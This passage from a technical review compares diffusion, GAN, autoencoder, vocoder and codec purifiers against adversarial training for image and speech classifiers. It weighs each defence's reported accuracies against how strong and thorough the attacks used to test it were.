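| adversarial training, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 63.86% | 39.11% | PGD | – |
| adversarial training, from a public leaderboard | a larger network | 79.0% | 65.1% | gradient attack, probably 10 steps | – |
| JPEG | standard weights | 71.0% | 0.3% | gradient attack | 5,000 |
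| DiffPure, first report | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 512 |
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | ResNet-50 | 71.48% | 38.71% | PGD, 20 steps | 512 |
| DiffPure, Kang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 28.13% | DiffAttack | perhaps 64 |
| DiffPure, vote of eight | DeiT-S | 77.34% | 32.81% | AutoAttack, exact gradient | 256 |
| DiffPure, right in all eight | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | AutoAttack, exact gradient | 256 |
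| Lee and Kim's purifier | ResNet-50 | 70.74% | 42.15% | PGD, 20 steps | 512 |
| CRDR, high realism, 2025 | standard weights | 62.0% | 19.2% | 400 exact-gradient steps | 5,000 |

Purification compares better with adversarial training on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's test, DiffPure and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 are level in robust accuracy, and DiffPure is 7.6 points ahead on clean images. But their attack took only 20 steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. CRDR's robust accuracy roughly halved when its testers increased the attack from ten steps to 400, so DiffPure's 38.71% could well fall under a longer attack too. Kang and colleagues' lower figure of 28.13% also suggests this.

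Purification compares best with adversarial training on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. An adversarially trained DeiT-S had 66.50% clean and 35.50% robust accuracy. DiffPure with a vote of eight scored nearly 11 points higher on clean images and less than three points lower under attack, but it has to purify every image eight times.

Neither comparison includes the larger adversarially trained networks, which have improved a great deal. The larger network in the table outperforms every purifier in both columns. AutoAttack would probably lower its 65.1% somewhat, but the network would still outperform DiffPure.

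### Why small differences mean little

If a defence gets a share $p$ of $n$ random test images right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

| Test images | Margin when accuracy is near 50% |
|---|---|
| 64 | 12.2 points |
| 256 | 6.1 points |
| 512 | 4.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

With 512 images, a measured 47% is compatible with a true value between about 43% and 51%. Two defences tested on separate samples of that size must differ by about six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Lee and Kim's "± 1.44" for DiffPure is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images, so it reflects the purifier's randomness but not the variation from the choice of images.

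Testing two defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between them. If two purifiers disagree on 60 of 512 images, and the first is right on 38 of those and the second on 22, the first leads by 16 images, or 3.1 points. The margin of error is about 15 images, so the lead is just significant. Papers rarely publish the image-by-image results needed for this calculation.

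Kang and colleagues' figures may be less precise than most. All nine of their robust accuracies for DiffPure, six on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, are exact multiples of 1/64. A test on 64 images would always produce such multiples, but a test on 512 images would be very unlikely to produce nine of them. If they did use 64 images, the close match between their 46.88% and Lee and Kim's 46.84% is partly luck, though the drop from 70.64% is still too large to be due to chance.

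The gap between 17.19% for AutoAttack and 10.16% for DiffHammer's attack, which Kassis and colleagues dismiss as random variation, amounts to 18 of 256 images. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce, even with two separate samples. DiffHammer's selective averaging may therefore help an attacker who can resubmit the same image. Under majority voting, the two attacks differ by three images, which is too few to distinguish them.

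### The price on clean images

An undefended WRN-28-10 classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. DiffPure reduced that by 5.8 points in Nie and colleagues' tests and by 4.7 in Lee and Kim's. The two figures differ partly because Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and Lee and Kim on 512 images. The 2021 adversarially trained network of the same design is 7.3 points less accurate than the undefended one. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly. DiffPure lowers that by 5 to 8 points, and adversarial training by about 12.

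The compressors cost more. JPEG loses 10 points and CRDR 19.

How much accuracy adversarial training loses on clean images depends heavily on the amount of data and computing power used. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points below the undefended WRN-28-10, and Huang and colleagues' is slightly above it. This comparison understates the loss, since ordinary training of networks that large would give a higher baseline. But a user choosing between finished systems cares about the final accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 both networks exceed every DiffPure result in the table.

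A purifier can recover some clean accuracy with more computation. Lee and Kim found that a vote over 40 purifications, with twice the usual number of noising steps, raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points and left robust accuracy about the same. Kassis and colleagues measured smaller gains of two to four points from eight or ten purifications.

### Unfamiliar attacks

Purification's main appeal is that it can be used without knowing the attack in advance. Nie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier and three kinds of attack, including StAdv, which bends the image slightly by moving pixels.

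| Defence | Clean | Cap of 8/255 | $L_2$ budget of 1 | Moved pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training on the cap | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| adversarial training on $L_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| adversarial training on moved pixels | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The adversarially trained networks do badly against attacks they were not trained on. DiffPure's robust accuracies are too high because the attacks used to measure them relied on the adjoint gradient. In later tests with another classifier, its accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack was a third lower. If its other two robust accuracies fell by the same proportion, DiffPure would still keep about 47% under the $L_2$ attack and 37% under the attack that moves pixels. This is a guess, but it leaves DiffPure far ahead of networks trained on a different attack.

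Modern adversarial training has closed much of this gap for moderate $L_2$ attacks. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the 2023 network that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained only against $L_\infty$ attacks has an accuracy of 69.78%. At the same budget, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% for DiffPure, DiffHammer reported 74.49% for an average run, and Kang and colleagues measured between 64% and 70%, depending on the classifier. A network trained against $L_2$ attacks reaches 84.86%, higher than all of these results.

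Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that neither family of defences is suited to. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, and a purifier's noise hides such fine changes well. This attack passes the image through a chain of small blurring filters, with separate weights at every pixel, so each change spreads over neighbouring pixels. Instead of capping the change to each pixel, it limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, to 0.05. Even with a majority vote of 128 purifications, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier didn't help, leaving 0.78%. The LPIPS limit has no equivalent pixel cap, so these figures can't be ranked with the earlier ones, but they do show that "works against any attack" is an overstatement.

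*TARO* (2026) describes a purifier that cleans the image by optimisation with a diffusion model. It reports that the purifier stays substantially more robust under this attack than one-step denoising and a DiffPure variant, which both fall to 0.0%. To check its gradients, the paper also tested the purifier on adversarial images made against the DiffPure variant, and the purifier withstood them. However, images made against another defence are weak evidence, and the direct attack averaged 20 draws, compared with the 128 that Kassis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

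### Combining the two families

Nie and colleagues reported that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness, but they measured this with the adjoint gradient. Lee and Kim found that it reduced robustness. The robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell from 69.03% on its own to 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, and to 52.97% when the purifier added noise for twice as many steps.

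Wang, Fu and colleagues combined each of three diffusion purifiers with each of two adversarially trained classifiers and tested every pair against four attacks. Under the most damaging attack on each pair, measured by average accuracy across runs, no purifier improved either classifier. DiffPure lowered one classifier's accuracy from 60.0% to 51.75% and the other's from 53.1% to 49.27%. The best of the six pairs matched the accuracy of its classifier alone. As with CRDR, the classifiers may be too specialised in unpurified images.

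Adversarial training on purification (AToP), by Lin and colleagues, trains the purifier instead. The system first applies random transformations that damage the perturbation, and a generative model then rebuilds the image. Training has two stages:

1. Train the generative model to rebuild clean images, as for an ordinary purifier.
2. Make adversarial examples, pass them through the purifier and a frozen classifier, and adjust the purifier so that the classifier gives the right label.

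DiffPure's denoiser learns only what clean images look like, so it may remove a detail that the classifier needs or keep an adversarial change that causes a misclassification. AToP's second stage, fine-tuning, penalises both mistakes directly. Lin and colleagues attribute higher robust accuracy to this fine-tuning. They also credit the random transformations with keeping the purifier from specialising in the training attack, so that it protects against unfamiliar attacks too.

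The hybrid is less convenient than purification alone. Its fine-tuning uses one particular classifier, so replacing the classifier may require repeating the fine-tuning, and each round needs new adversarial examples.

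## Rebuilding speech with GANs, vocoders, codecs and diffusion models

The generative models that rebuild images can also rebuild speech. An attacker changes the speech waveform, but most speech models take a spectrogram computed from it as input, so a designer must first choose whether to rebuild the waveform or the spectrogram.

### From waveform to spectrogram and back

A spectrogram is a table that gives the strength of each frequency in each short stretch of sound, or frame. Speech models usually group the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing, and take the logarithm of each band's strength. With 80 bands and a new frame every 10 milliseconds, one second of speech becomes 8,000 numbers, half as many as the waveform's 16,000 samples.

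A spectrogram leaves out phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. This doesn't matter if the protected model reads spectrograms, because the defence can pass on a rebuilt spectrogram directly. But a recogniser that takes raw audio needs a new waveform, and the defence has to get the phase from somewhere:

- It can reuse the phase of the input. This gives the best sound, but the input may have been attacked, and part of the perturbation can survive in its phase.
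- The Griffin-Lim algorithm starts from a guess, converts back and forth between waveform and spectrogram, and each time keeps the new phase but restores the wanted strengths. It adds audible distortion.
- A neural vocoder, a network trained on real speech, generates a whole new waveform from the spectrogram.

Recordings also vary in length, whereas an image generator produces images of one size. A speech defence must therefore cut each recording into pieces, resize it to a fixed shape, or use a network that accepts any length.

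A reconstruction for speech recognition must keep the words but can change the voice slightly. Speaker verification depends on the voice, so the same change makes the recording useless, while a blurred consonant, which could change a word in a transcript, may do little harm.

### Defense-GAN on spectrograms

Defense-GAN searches for the generator output closest to the input. Joshi and colleagues adapted it to log-mel spectrograms, using a generator that produces patches of 80 frames, or about 0.8 seconds if frames are 10 milliseconds apart. The defence rebuilds a recording one patch at a time, searching for the best match to each. With the search settings usual for images, ten seconds of speech would take 13 searches, with a total of 26,000 forward and 26,000 backward passes through the generator.

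They trained it as a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator, now called a critic, gives each spectrogram a score instead of a probability:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z))\big].$$

The critic is trained to score real speech higher than generated speech. Its score may not change faster than its input, because otherwise training could make the gap between the scores arbitrarily large.

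The rebuilt spectrograms were still too smooth. They lacked fine detail that the speaker model needed, so it made more mistakes on unattacked speech. Joshi and colleagues therefore mixed each rebuilt spectrogram $x^*$ with the original $x$:

$$x_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha x^* + (1-\alpha)x .$$

At $\alpha = 0.25$ the defence gave no benefit, and at 0.75 clean accuracy fell to 72%. The chosen value, 0.5, kept clean accuracy at about 96%.

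This repair lets half of the attacker's change to the log-mel spectrogram reach the speaker model, even if the generator removes all of it from its own output, because half of the mix is the unprocessed input. An attacker using small perturbations could roughly compensate by doubling them. Mixing also makes BPDA more accurate, because its identity gradient points in exactly the right direction for the input half of the mix.

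### Three GANs for speech recognition

In *Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) also search for a generator output that matches the input. Their generator receives a learned class code along with the random numbers. They convert the recording into a spectrogram with a wavelet transform, resize the spectrogram to 128 × 128, and turn the rebuilt spectrogram back into sound using the original phase.

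The search doesn't compare the two spectrograms value by value. It uses a measure based on the chordal distance between their eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a square matrix stretches space. For two eigenvalues $\lambda$ and $\mu$, this distance is

$$\frac{|\lambda-\mu|}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}\,\sqrt{1+\mu^2}} .$$

The team's earlier work had found that adversarial spectrograms stand out more clearly by this measure. But very different matrices can share the same eigenvalues. For example, swapping time and frequency in a square spectrogram leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so spectrograms with similar eigenvalues may not represent similar sounds.

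The second version, *Cyclic Defense GAN Against Speech Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021), addresses unstable training. The first GAN collapsed after fewer than 10,000 training iterations, producing only a few kinds of spectrogram. The cyclic version trains a second generator alongside the first to keep training stable. At test time, it finds a code that matches the input, then adjusts the code until the two generators' outputs agree.

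*Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) uses five discriminators with filters of different sizes. It also uses a Sobolev critic, whose squared slope only has to stay below a limit on average, whereas a Wasserstein critic must respect the limit everywhere. A new term in the search penalises the direct difference between the two spectrograms, because the eigenvalue measure could be small even when they were not alike. The phase comes from Griffin-Lim.

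The table shows the word error rates the three papers report for attacked recordings. The later papers also report tests of the class-conditional version for comparison.

| Attack and recogniser | Class-conditional, 2020 | Class-conditional, in the cyclic paper | Class-conditional, in the Sobolev paper | Cyclic | Sobolev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, DeepSpeech | 5.4% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
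| genetic algorithm, DeepSpeech | 4.0% | – | 15.0% | – | 5.0% |
| Yakura, DeepSpeech | – | 16.0% | – | 11.5% | – |
| Metamorph, DeepSpeech | – | 10.3% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 6.8% |
| multi-objective, DeepSpeech | – | 12.3% | 15.7% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Imperio, Kaldi | – | 12.9% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Robust Attack, Lingvo | 7.3% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |

Within each paper, the new defence beats the older one in almost every comparison, but the figures are hard to compare across papers. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the class-conditional version's error rate was about three times as high in the later papers as in the first. The baselines varied even more. Against the genetic attack, ordinary audio compression had an error rate of 3.8% in the 2020 paper, slightly better than the GAN, and 27.4% in the Sobolev paper. The recordings and target phrases were sampled randomly and separately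 for each paper, which may explain part of the variation.

None of the attacks in the table takes the defence into account. Several average their gradients over random transformations, as EOT does, but those transformations simulate the acoustics of different rooms so that the attack still works when someone plays it through a loudspeaker. Most of the attacks are also targeted. A perturbation tuned to produce one exact sentence is easy to disrupt, as the compression baseline shows, so the table is weak evidence of robustness. The tables in all three papers leave out unattacked recordings, so they don't show how many errors the defences cause.

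Esmaeilpour and colleagues ran one brief adaptive test, on the class-conditional version, and acknowledge that BPDA was effective against it. The defence's search needed 2.4 times as many steps with DeepSpeech and 3.1 times as many with Lingvo to return to about the same error rates. They don't give the error rate at the original number of steps, and it is unclear whether they aimed the attack at the longer search. If they didn't, the error rates may have recovered only because the attack no longer matched the defence.

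In the Sobolev paper, Esmaeilpour and colleagues write that the class-conditional version may fail on recordings longer than six seconds. They add that their newer search may never converge on long, noisy recordings, and that with several speakers the perturbation may reappear in the rebuilt audio.

### A denoising autoencoder

Joshi and colleagues' second defence replaces the search with a variational autoencoder, which rebuilds a log-mel spectrogram in one pass. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into a range of likely codes $q(z|x)$, and its decoder turns a code $z$ drawn from that range back into a spectrogram. Training maximises

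$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log P(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,P(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that differ from the standard bell curve $P(z)$, and this creates the bottleneck. For one number in the code with a mean of zero, specifying it to within a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.32 to the penalty, and specifying it to within 0.1 adds 1.81. The network will therefore store a detail precisely only if the better reconstruction outweighs the added penalty. A small perturbation should disappear in the remaining imprecision.

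The bottleneck is even narrower because the encoder shrinks the spectrogram several times in both time and frequency. During training, the encoder receives speech with added noise and reverberation, and the decoder has to produce the original, so the network learns to discard disturbances in general without seeing any adversarial examples.

The argument assumes that a small change to the input makes a small change to the code. But the encoder is a neural network, and an attacker can search for a quiet sound that changes the code a lot. Exact gradients make this search easy, as with Defense-VAE. The autoencoder was easier to train than the GAN, and larger networks gave better reconstructions.

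### A vocoder as a defence

The other speech-specific defence from Joshi and colleagues uses Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder that engineers normally use for speech synthesis. It works as follows:

1. Compute the log-mel spectrogram of the incoming recording and discard the waveform.
2. Draw one random number for each sample of the new waveform.
3. Pass the random numbers and the spectrogram through the generator once.
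4. Give the new waveform to the speech model.

The spectrogram controls what the generator produces, so no search is needed. The generator also accepts recordings of any length. Its training combines the usual adversarial loss from a discriminator with a loss that compares the spectrograms of real and generated speech at several window lengths. Long windows separate close frequencies, while short ones show more precisely when a sound begins.

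A vocoder discards the attacker's phase and any detail too fine for the mel bands. But Joshi and colleagues' speaker model also reads an 80-band log-mel spectrogram, so much of what misleads that model is also in the vocoder's input. The vocoder can remove it only if the generator, having learned from real speech, turns an unnatural spectrogram into a natural waveform, so the training data matter. A vocoder trained on VoxCeleb2, which has recordings of thousands of people, worked better on both clean and attacked speech than a public one trained on the less varied Arctic voices.

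The whole chain is differentiable, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it. The random numbers in step 2 make the output vary slightly between runs, so a thorough test should average over draws.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound into a sequence of whole numbers and rebuilds it from them. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers $r_1$. The codec then replaces that list with entries from a series of learned tables, called codebooks. Prescott and colleagues describe this process, residual vector quantisation, as

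$$q_k = \arg\min_{e\in C_k}\|r_k-e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k .$$

The codec finds the entry in the first codebook $C_1$ closest to $r_1$ and subtracts it, then does the same to the remainder with the second codebook, and so on through the rest. The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries, $q_1 + \dots + q_N$, so each further codebook adds finer detail.

Suppose $r_1$ is a single number and the three codebooks contain {−1, 0, 1}, {−0.33, 0, 0.33} and {−0.11, 0, 0.11}. The table shows what the decoder receives for four inputs.

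| Codebooks kept | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

An attacker who raises 0.68 to 0.71 achieves nothing at any depth. Raising 0.49 to 0.51 crosses a boundary, and the jump is largest when the codec keeps only one codebook. Using fewer codebooks makes boundaries rarer, but crossing one does more damage. It also makes the codec reproduce clean speech less accurately, as when 0.68 becomes 1. Adding codebooks makes the speech clearer but lets more of the perturbation through. A designer might hope that an intermediate depth works best.

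Codebook counts are not directly comparable across codecs because the bitrate per codebook varies. Six codebooks take 4.5 kilobits per second in EnCodec and DAC (750 bits per second each), while 32 take 4.4 kilobits per second in Mimi (about 140 bits per second each). Uncompressed 16-bit speech at 16,000 samples per second takes 256 kilobits per second, so all three codecs discard most of the information in the signal.

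As with ordinary rounding, the output of the codebook search stays constant between boundaries, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. BPDA can treat the codec as the identity, but that ignores where the boundaries are. A better substitute, which Prescott and colleagues use in one of their attacks, replaces the nearest entry with an average of all entries, giving more weight to the closer ones:

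$$w_{k,j} = \frac{e^{-\|r_k-e_{k,j}\|_2^2/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{-\|r_k-e_{k,\ell}\|_2^2/\tau}} .$$

The average changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker can use its gradient to push the input towards another entry. The attack gradually lowers $\tau$, which concentrates the weight on the nearest entry and brings the substitute closer to the real codec.

### Diffusion on audio

AudioPure, Wu and colleagues' diffusion defence for spoken commands, applies DiffPure's method directly to the waveform, so it does not need to recover phase.

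Audio diffusion models usually add noise in whole steps. *De-AntiFake* (2025) gives each step as

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t ,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise and $\beta_t$ sets the amount. Suppose $\beta_t$ is 0.0001 in each of three steps. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is 17 times a perturbation cap of 0.001. That would be faint on an image, but it is only 9 decibels quieter than speech with a typical sample size of 0.05. DiffPure's usual noise on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.32, would drown most speech. The smaller budgets in speech allow a purifier to use much less noise, and the quietness of speech requires it.

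*De-AntiFake* uses this kind of purification as an attack. Some people add small perturbations to recordings of their own voice to stop others from cloning it, and *De-AntiFake* runs diffusion on the waveform to remove this protection.

Speaker verification has several diffusion purifiers of its own. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, compare their designs:

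| Purifier | What it does to the recording | How the waveform returns |
|---|---|---|
| AudioPure | adds some noise to the waveform, then removes it | directly from the diffusion model |
| DAP | adds no noise first, and runs the full denoising process on the attacked waveform | directly from the diffusion model |
| TDAP | extends DAP with text as a further guide | as in DAP |
| two-stage purifier | cleans a compressed form of the mel spectrogram | from a vocoder |

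DAP's output sounds better than AudioPure's because DAP doesn't add noise first, but its full denoising process is slow. DAP also needs a large set of adversarial recordings for training, so it loses one of purification's main advantages, which is not needing adversarial examples. The two-stage purifier is faster because it works on a smaller representation, but its vocoder lowers the sound quality.

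Bai and colleagues also ran AudioPure in front of a speaker verifier with and without its denoising steps, and the equal error rates on attacked speech were very close. The added noise provided most of the protection. One likely reason is that engineers often train speaker models on noisy recordings, so they can cope with the noise without a denoiser. If so, denoising may matter more for a model trained only on clean speech, or when someone has to listen to the result.

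### Detecting attacks by rebuilding

A system can also use the rebuilt recording only to check the original. It processes both versions and rejects the input if the results differ too much. Clean speech should give nearly the same result both times, but an attack should not if rebuilding disrupts it.

WaveGuard (2021) applies this idea to speech recognition. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) lists its five transformations. Downsampling, quantising and filtering are simple preprocessing. The other two reduce the speech to a more compact description, either a mel spectrogram or linear predictive coding, which predicts each sample from the ones before it. WaveGuard transcribes the recording before and after the transformation. The two transcripts agree for clean speech, but the character error rate rises sharply for an adversarial example.

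A speaker verifier returns a similarity score instead of a transcript, so Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, compare the score $s$ of the original recording with the score $s'$ of a version rebuilt by Parallel WaveGAN. They flag the recording if

$$|s-s'| > \tau ,$$

and choose the threshold $\tau$ from genuine recordings alone, so that it flags a stated share of them. The detector therefore needs no examples of attacks.

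Detection can succeed even when purification fails. Suppose the verifier accepts scores above 0.4. An impostor's clean recording scores 0.10, and 0.12 after rebuilding. An attack raises the score to 0.80, and rebuilding lowers it to 0.50. The verifier would still accept the rebuilt recording, but a detector can flag the attack because the score changed by 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the clean recording.

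Wu and colleagues found much the same when they attacked the verifier alone with BIM. They capped the perturbation at 5 to 20, probably in 16-bit steps (about 0.00015 to 0.0006 on a scale from −1 to 1). At the smallest cap, the attack raised the equal error rate from 2.88% to 74.04%. This rate can exceed 50% because the attack pushes impostors' scores above those of genuine speakers. Rebuilding the speech lowered it only to 30.37%, and at the largest cap only from 99.33% to 87.58%. They conclude that a vocoder alone cannot protect speaker verification, although Joshi and colleagues had found it effective for speaker identification. Rebuilding did have the small effect on clean speech that a detector needs, raising the error rate only to 3.39%.

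The table gives the share of attacked recordings that each method detected.

| Genuine recordings flagged | Vocoder, cap 5 | Griffin-Lim, cap 5 | Vocoder, cap 20 | Griffin-Lim, cap 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.3% | 68.1% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| 1% | 81.6% | 56.1% | 98.9% | 88.0% |
| 0.5% | 78.2% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| 0.1% | 68.6% | 41.0% | 96.0% | 72.5% |

Griffin-Lim here starts from the mel spectrogram, as the vocoder does. It undid the attack slightly better than the vocoder at the smallest perturbation cap, with an equal error rate of 26.67%. It was a worse detector because it distorts genuine speech more, so the detection threshold has to be higher and more attacks fall below it.

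Wu and colleagues describe the vocoder as independent of the dataset because one trained on a separate collection in six languages also worked. But that vocoder did noticeably worse in the hardest setting, detecting 53.2% of attacks at a cap of 5 with the system set to flag 0.1% of genuine recordings. Bai and colleagues warn that the threshold can vary with the speaker model and the type of recording, so it may need adjusting for each system.

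The results for a simple Gaussian filter point to a weakness of the whole approach. With 5% of genuine recordings flagged, the filter detected 68.6% of attacks when perturbations were capped at 5, but only 34.5% when the cap was 20. The larger perturbations probably survived the filtering, so the score hardly changed. An attacker who knows about the vocoder could try to do the same by raising $s$ and $s'$ together. In the example, an attack that scores 0.80 before rebuilding and 0.78 afterwards would pass unnoticed. Tramèr and colleagues used this strategy to break the speech detector that compares two transcripts. Wu and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

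Most alarms may be false, even when attackers ignore the detector. Suppose a telephone service receives a million calls, 100 of which are attacks at a cap of 5. With a threshold that flags 1% of genuine calls, the vocoder catches about 82 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, it catches about 69 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms.

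## Results on speech

In 2021, a vocoder defence kept speaker identification at 99.5% accuracy under an attack that reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero. When the same attack used exact gradients, accuracy with the vocoder fell to 0.8%. Neural codecs have since proved less robust than they first appeared, in a similar way, and diffusion purifiers for speech have not yet been tested strongly enough to show whether they are robust. The best result on speaker identification comes from adding loud random noise, which has not been thoroughly attacked either.

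### Five defences on one task

Joshi and colleagues ran the main comparison of these defences at the time, testing adversarial training against four ways of processing the input: added noise, Defense-GAN, a variational autoencoder and the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder. They also tested adding noise before the autoencoder and the vocoder. The task was to identify which of 40 people was speaking in each of 1,283 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The network was trained on about 6,000 voices from VoxCeleb2, then on about four minutes of speech from each of the 40 speakers.

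The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Identity" means that the attacker used BPDA's identity gradient for the generative model, and "exact" means that the attacker computed the true gradient. The numbers above the BIM columns are caps on the change to each sample.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM 0.01 | BIM 0.0001 | BIM 0.001 | BIM 0.01 | BIM 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
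| adversarial training, PGD, caps up to 0.01 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 8.9 | 30.3 |
| adversarial training, PGD, cap 0.001 | 97.2 | 77.8 | 96.7 | 90.3 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| adversarial training, FGSM, caps up to 0.01 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 77.0 | 24.5 | 7.2 | 32.3 |
| noise | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 |
| Defense-GAN, identity | 96.3 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 60.9 |
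| autoencoder, identity | 98.9 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 67.2 | 12.7 | 0.9 | 56.1 |
| autoencoder, exact | 99.4 | 94.2 | 92.3 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 50.2 |
| vocoder, identity | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| vocoder, exact | 97.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| noise, then autoencoder, identity | 95.2 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 63.1 | 95.5 |
| noise, then autoencoder, exact | 95.2 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 19.1 | 95.8 |
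| noise, then vocoder, identity | 95.6 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| noise, then vocoder, exact | 95.8 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 92.8 |

The identity gradient probably fails so badly on the vocoder because the vocoder generates a new waveform with its own phase. Raising one sample of the input does not necessarily raise the matching sample of the output.

Running the attack for more steps did not reveal the vocoder's weakness to exact gradients. The main tests seem to have used seven BIM steps. When Joshi and colleagues ran 50 or 100 steps with the identity gradient, sometimes from ten random starting points, the vocoder still kept over 99% accuracy at perturbation caps of 0.001 and 0.01. About seven steps with exact gradients lowered accuracy far more than 100 steps with the identity gradient, which pointed in a useless direction.

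Some of the reported accuracies, such as 60.94% and 1.41%, are impossible for 1,283 recordings but correspond to whole numbers out of 640, so the attacks probably ran on about half the recordings. The margin of error is then about one percentage point for accuracies near 98% and four points for those near 50%, too small to affect the main comparisons.

### A fairer look at adversarial training

Joshi and colleagues' summary makes adversarial training look poor because it includes only the networks trained on caps up to 0.01. The PGD version of these loses a quarter of its clean accuracy. A network trained with a cap of 0.001 has 97.2% clean accuracy, about the same as the vocoder's. Its accuracy under BIM at that cap is 90.3%, compared with 36.4% for the vocoder and 35.3% for the autoencoder under exact gradients.

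With perturbations capped at 0.01, that network's accuracy falls to 19.8%. Training on larger perturbations raises this to 39.4% but lowers clean accuracy. PGD training with caps above 0.01 did not converge.

Adversarial training may be able to do better than this with more data. The network had only about 160 minutes of speech from the 40 speakers, whereas adversarial training on images improved greatly once researchers added millions of generated images. Nobody in this comparison tried adding generated speech.

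Joshi and colleagues conclude that noise followed by the vocoder is the best defence, with an average accuracy of 93% across attacks compared with 52% for the undefended network. That average was measured with the identity gradient. Under exact gradients, noise alone does better than the combination in every column of the table, by 11 points at a cap of 0.01, so the vocoder seems to add errors without adding robustness.

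### How thoroughly the noise was tested

The noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a typical speech sample has an amplitude of 0.05, the noise is about 12 decibels louder than the voice. The network can still identify speakers because Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on noisy recordings, and because it only has to tell 40 known speakers apart. They found that the noise had to be about ten times as large as the cap on the attacker's perturbation to be effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 protected the network almost completely when the cap was 0.001, but not at all when it was 0.01.

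Their experiments also separate the effect of the noise from that of the fine-tuning. Without noise at test time, the fine-tuned network kept 17.2% accuracy at a cap of 0.001 and 0.5% at 0.01. With noise, it kept almost 98% at both. Nearly all the measured robustness therefore comes from the noise, which is also the part of the defence whose robustness is most likely to be overestimated when tested with a weak attack.

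Several details suggest that the attack was weak. Joshi and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over random draws of the noise. If each step used a single draw, the attacker computed each gradient on a recording with noise 20 times as large as the perturbation cap, and seven steps would average out very little of that noise. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 96.9% of recordings even though it does not limit the size of the perturbation, probably because it took only ten steps for each value of its constant.

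The only longer attacks on a noise defence targeted noise followed by the vocoder and used the identity gradient. They reduced accuracy from about 95% to between 70% and 78%. Raising the perturbation cap from 0.001 to 0.01 made little difference, as did raising the number of steps from 50 to 100. A working attack should do more damage with a cap ten times larger, so part of the drop may have another cause. Nobody reported a longer attack on noise alone, or one using exact gradients on either combination of noise and the vocoder.

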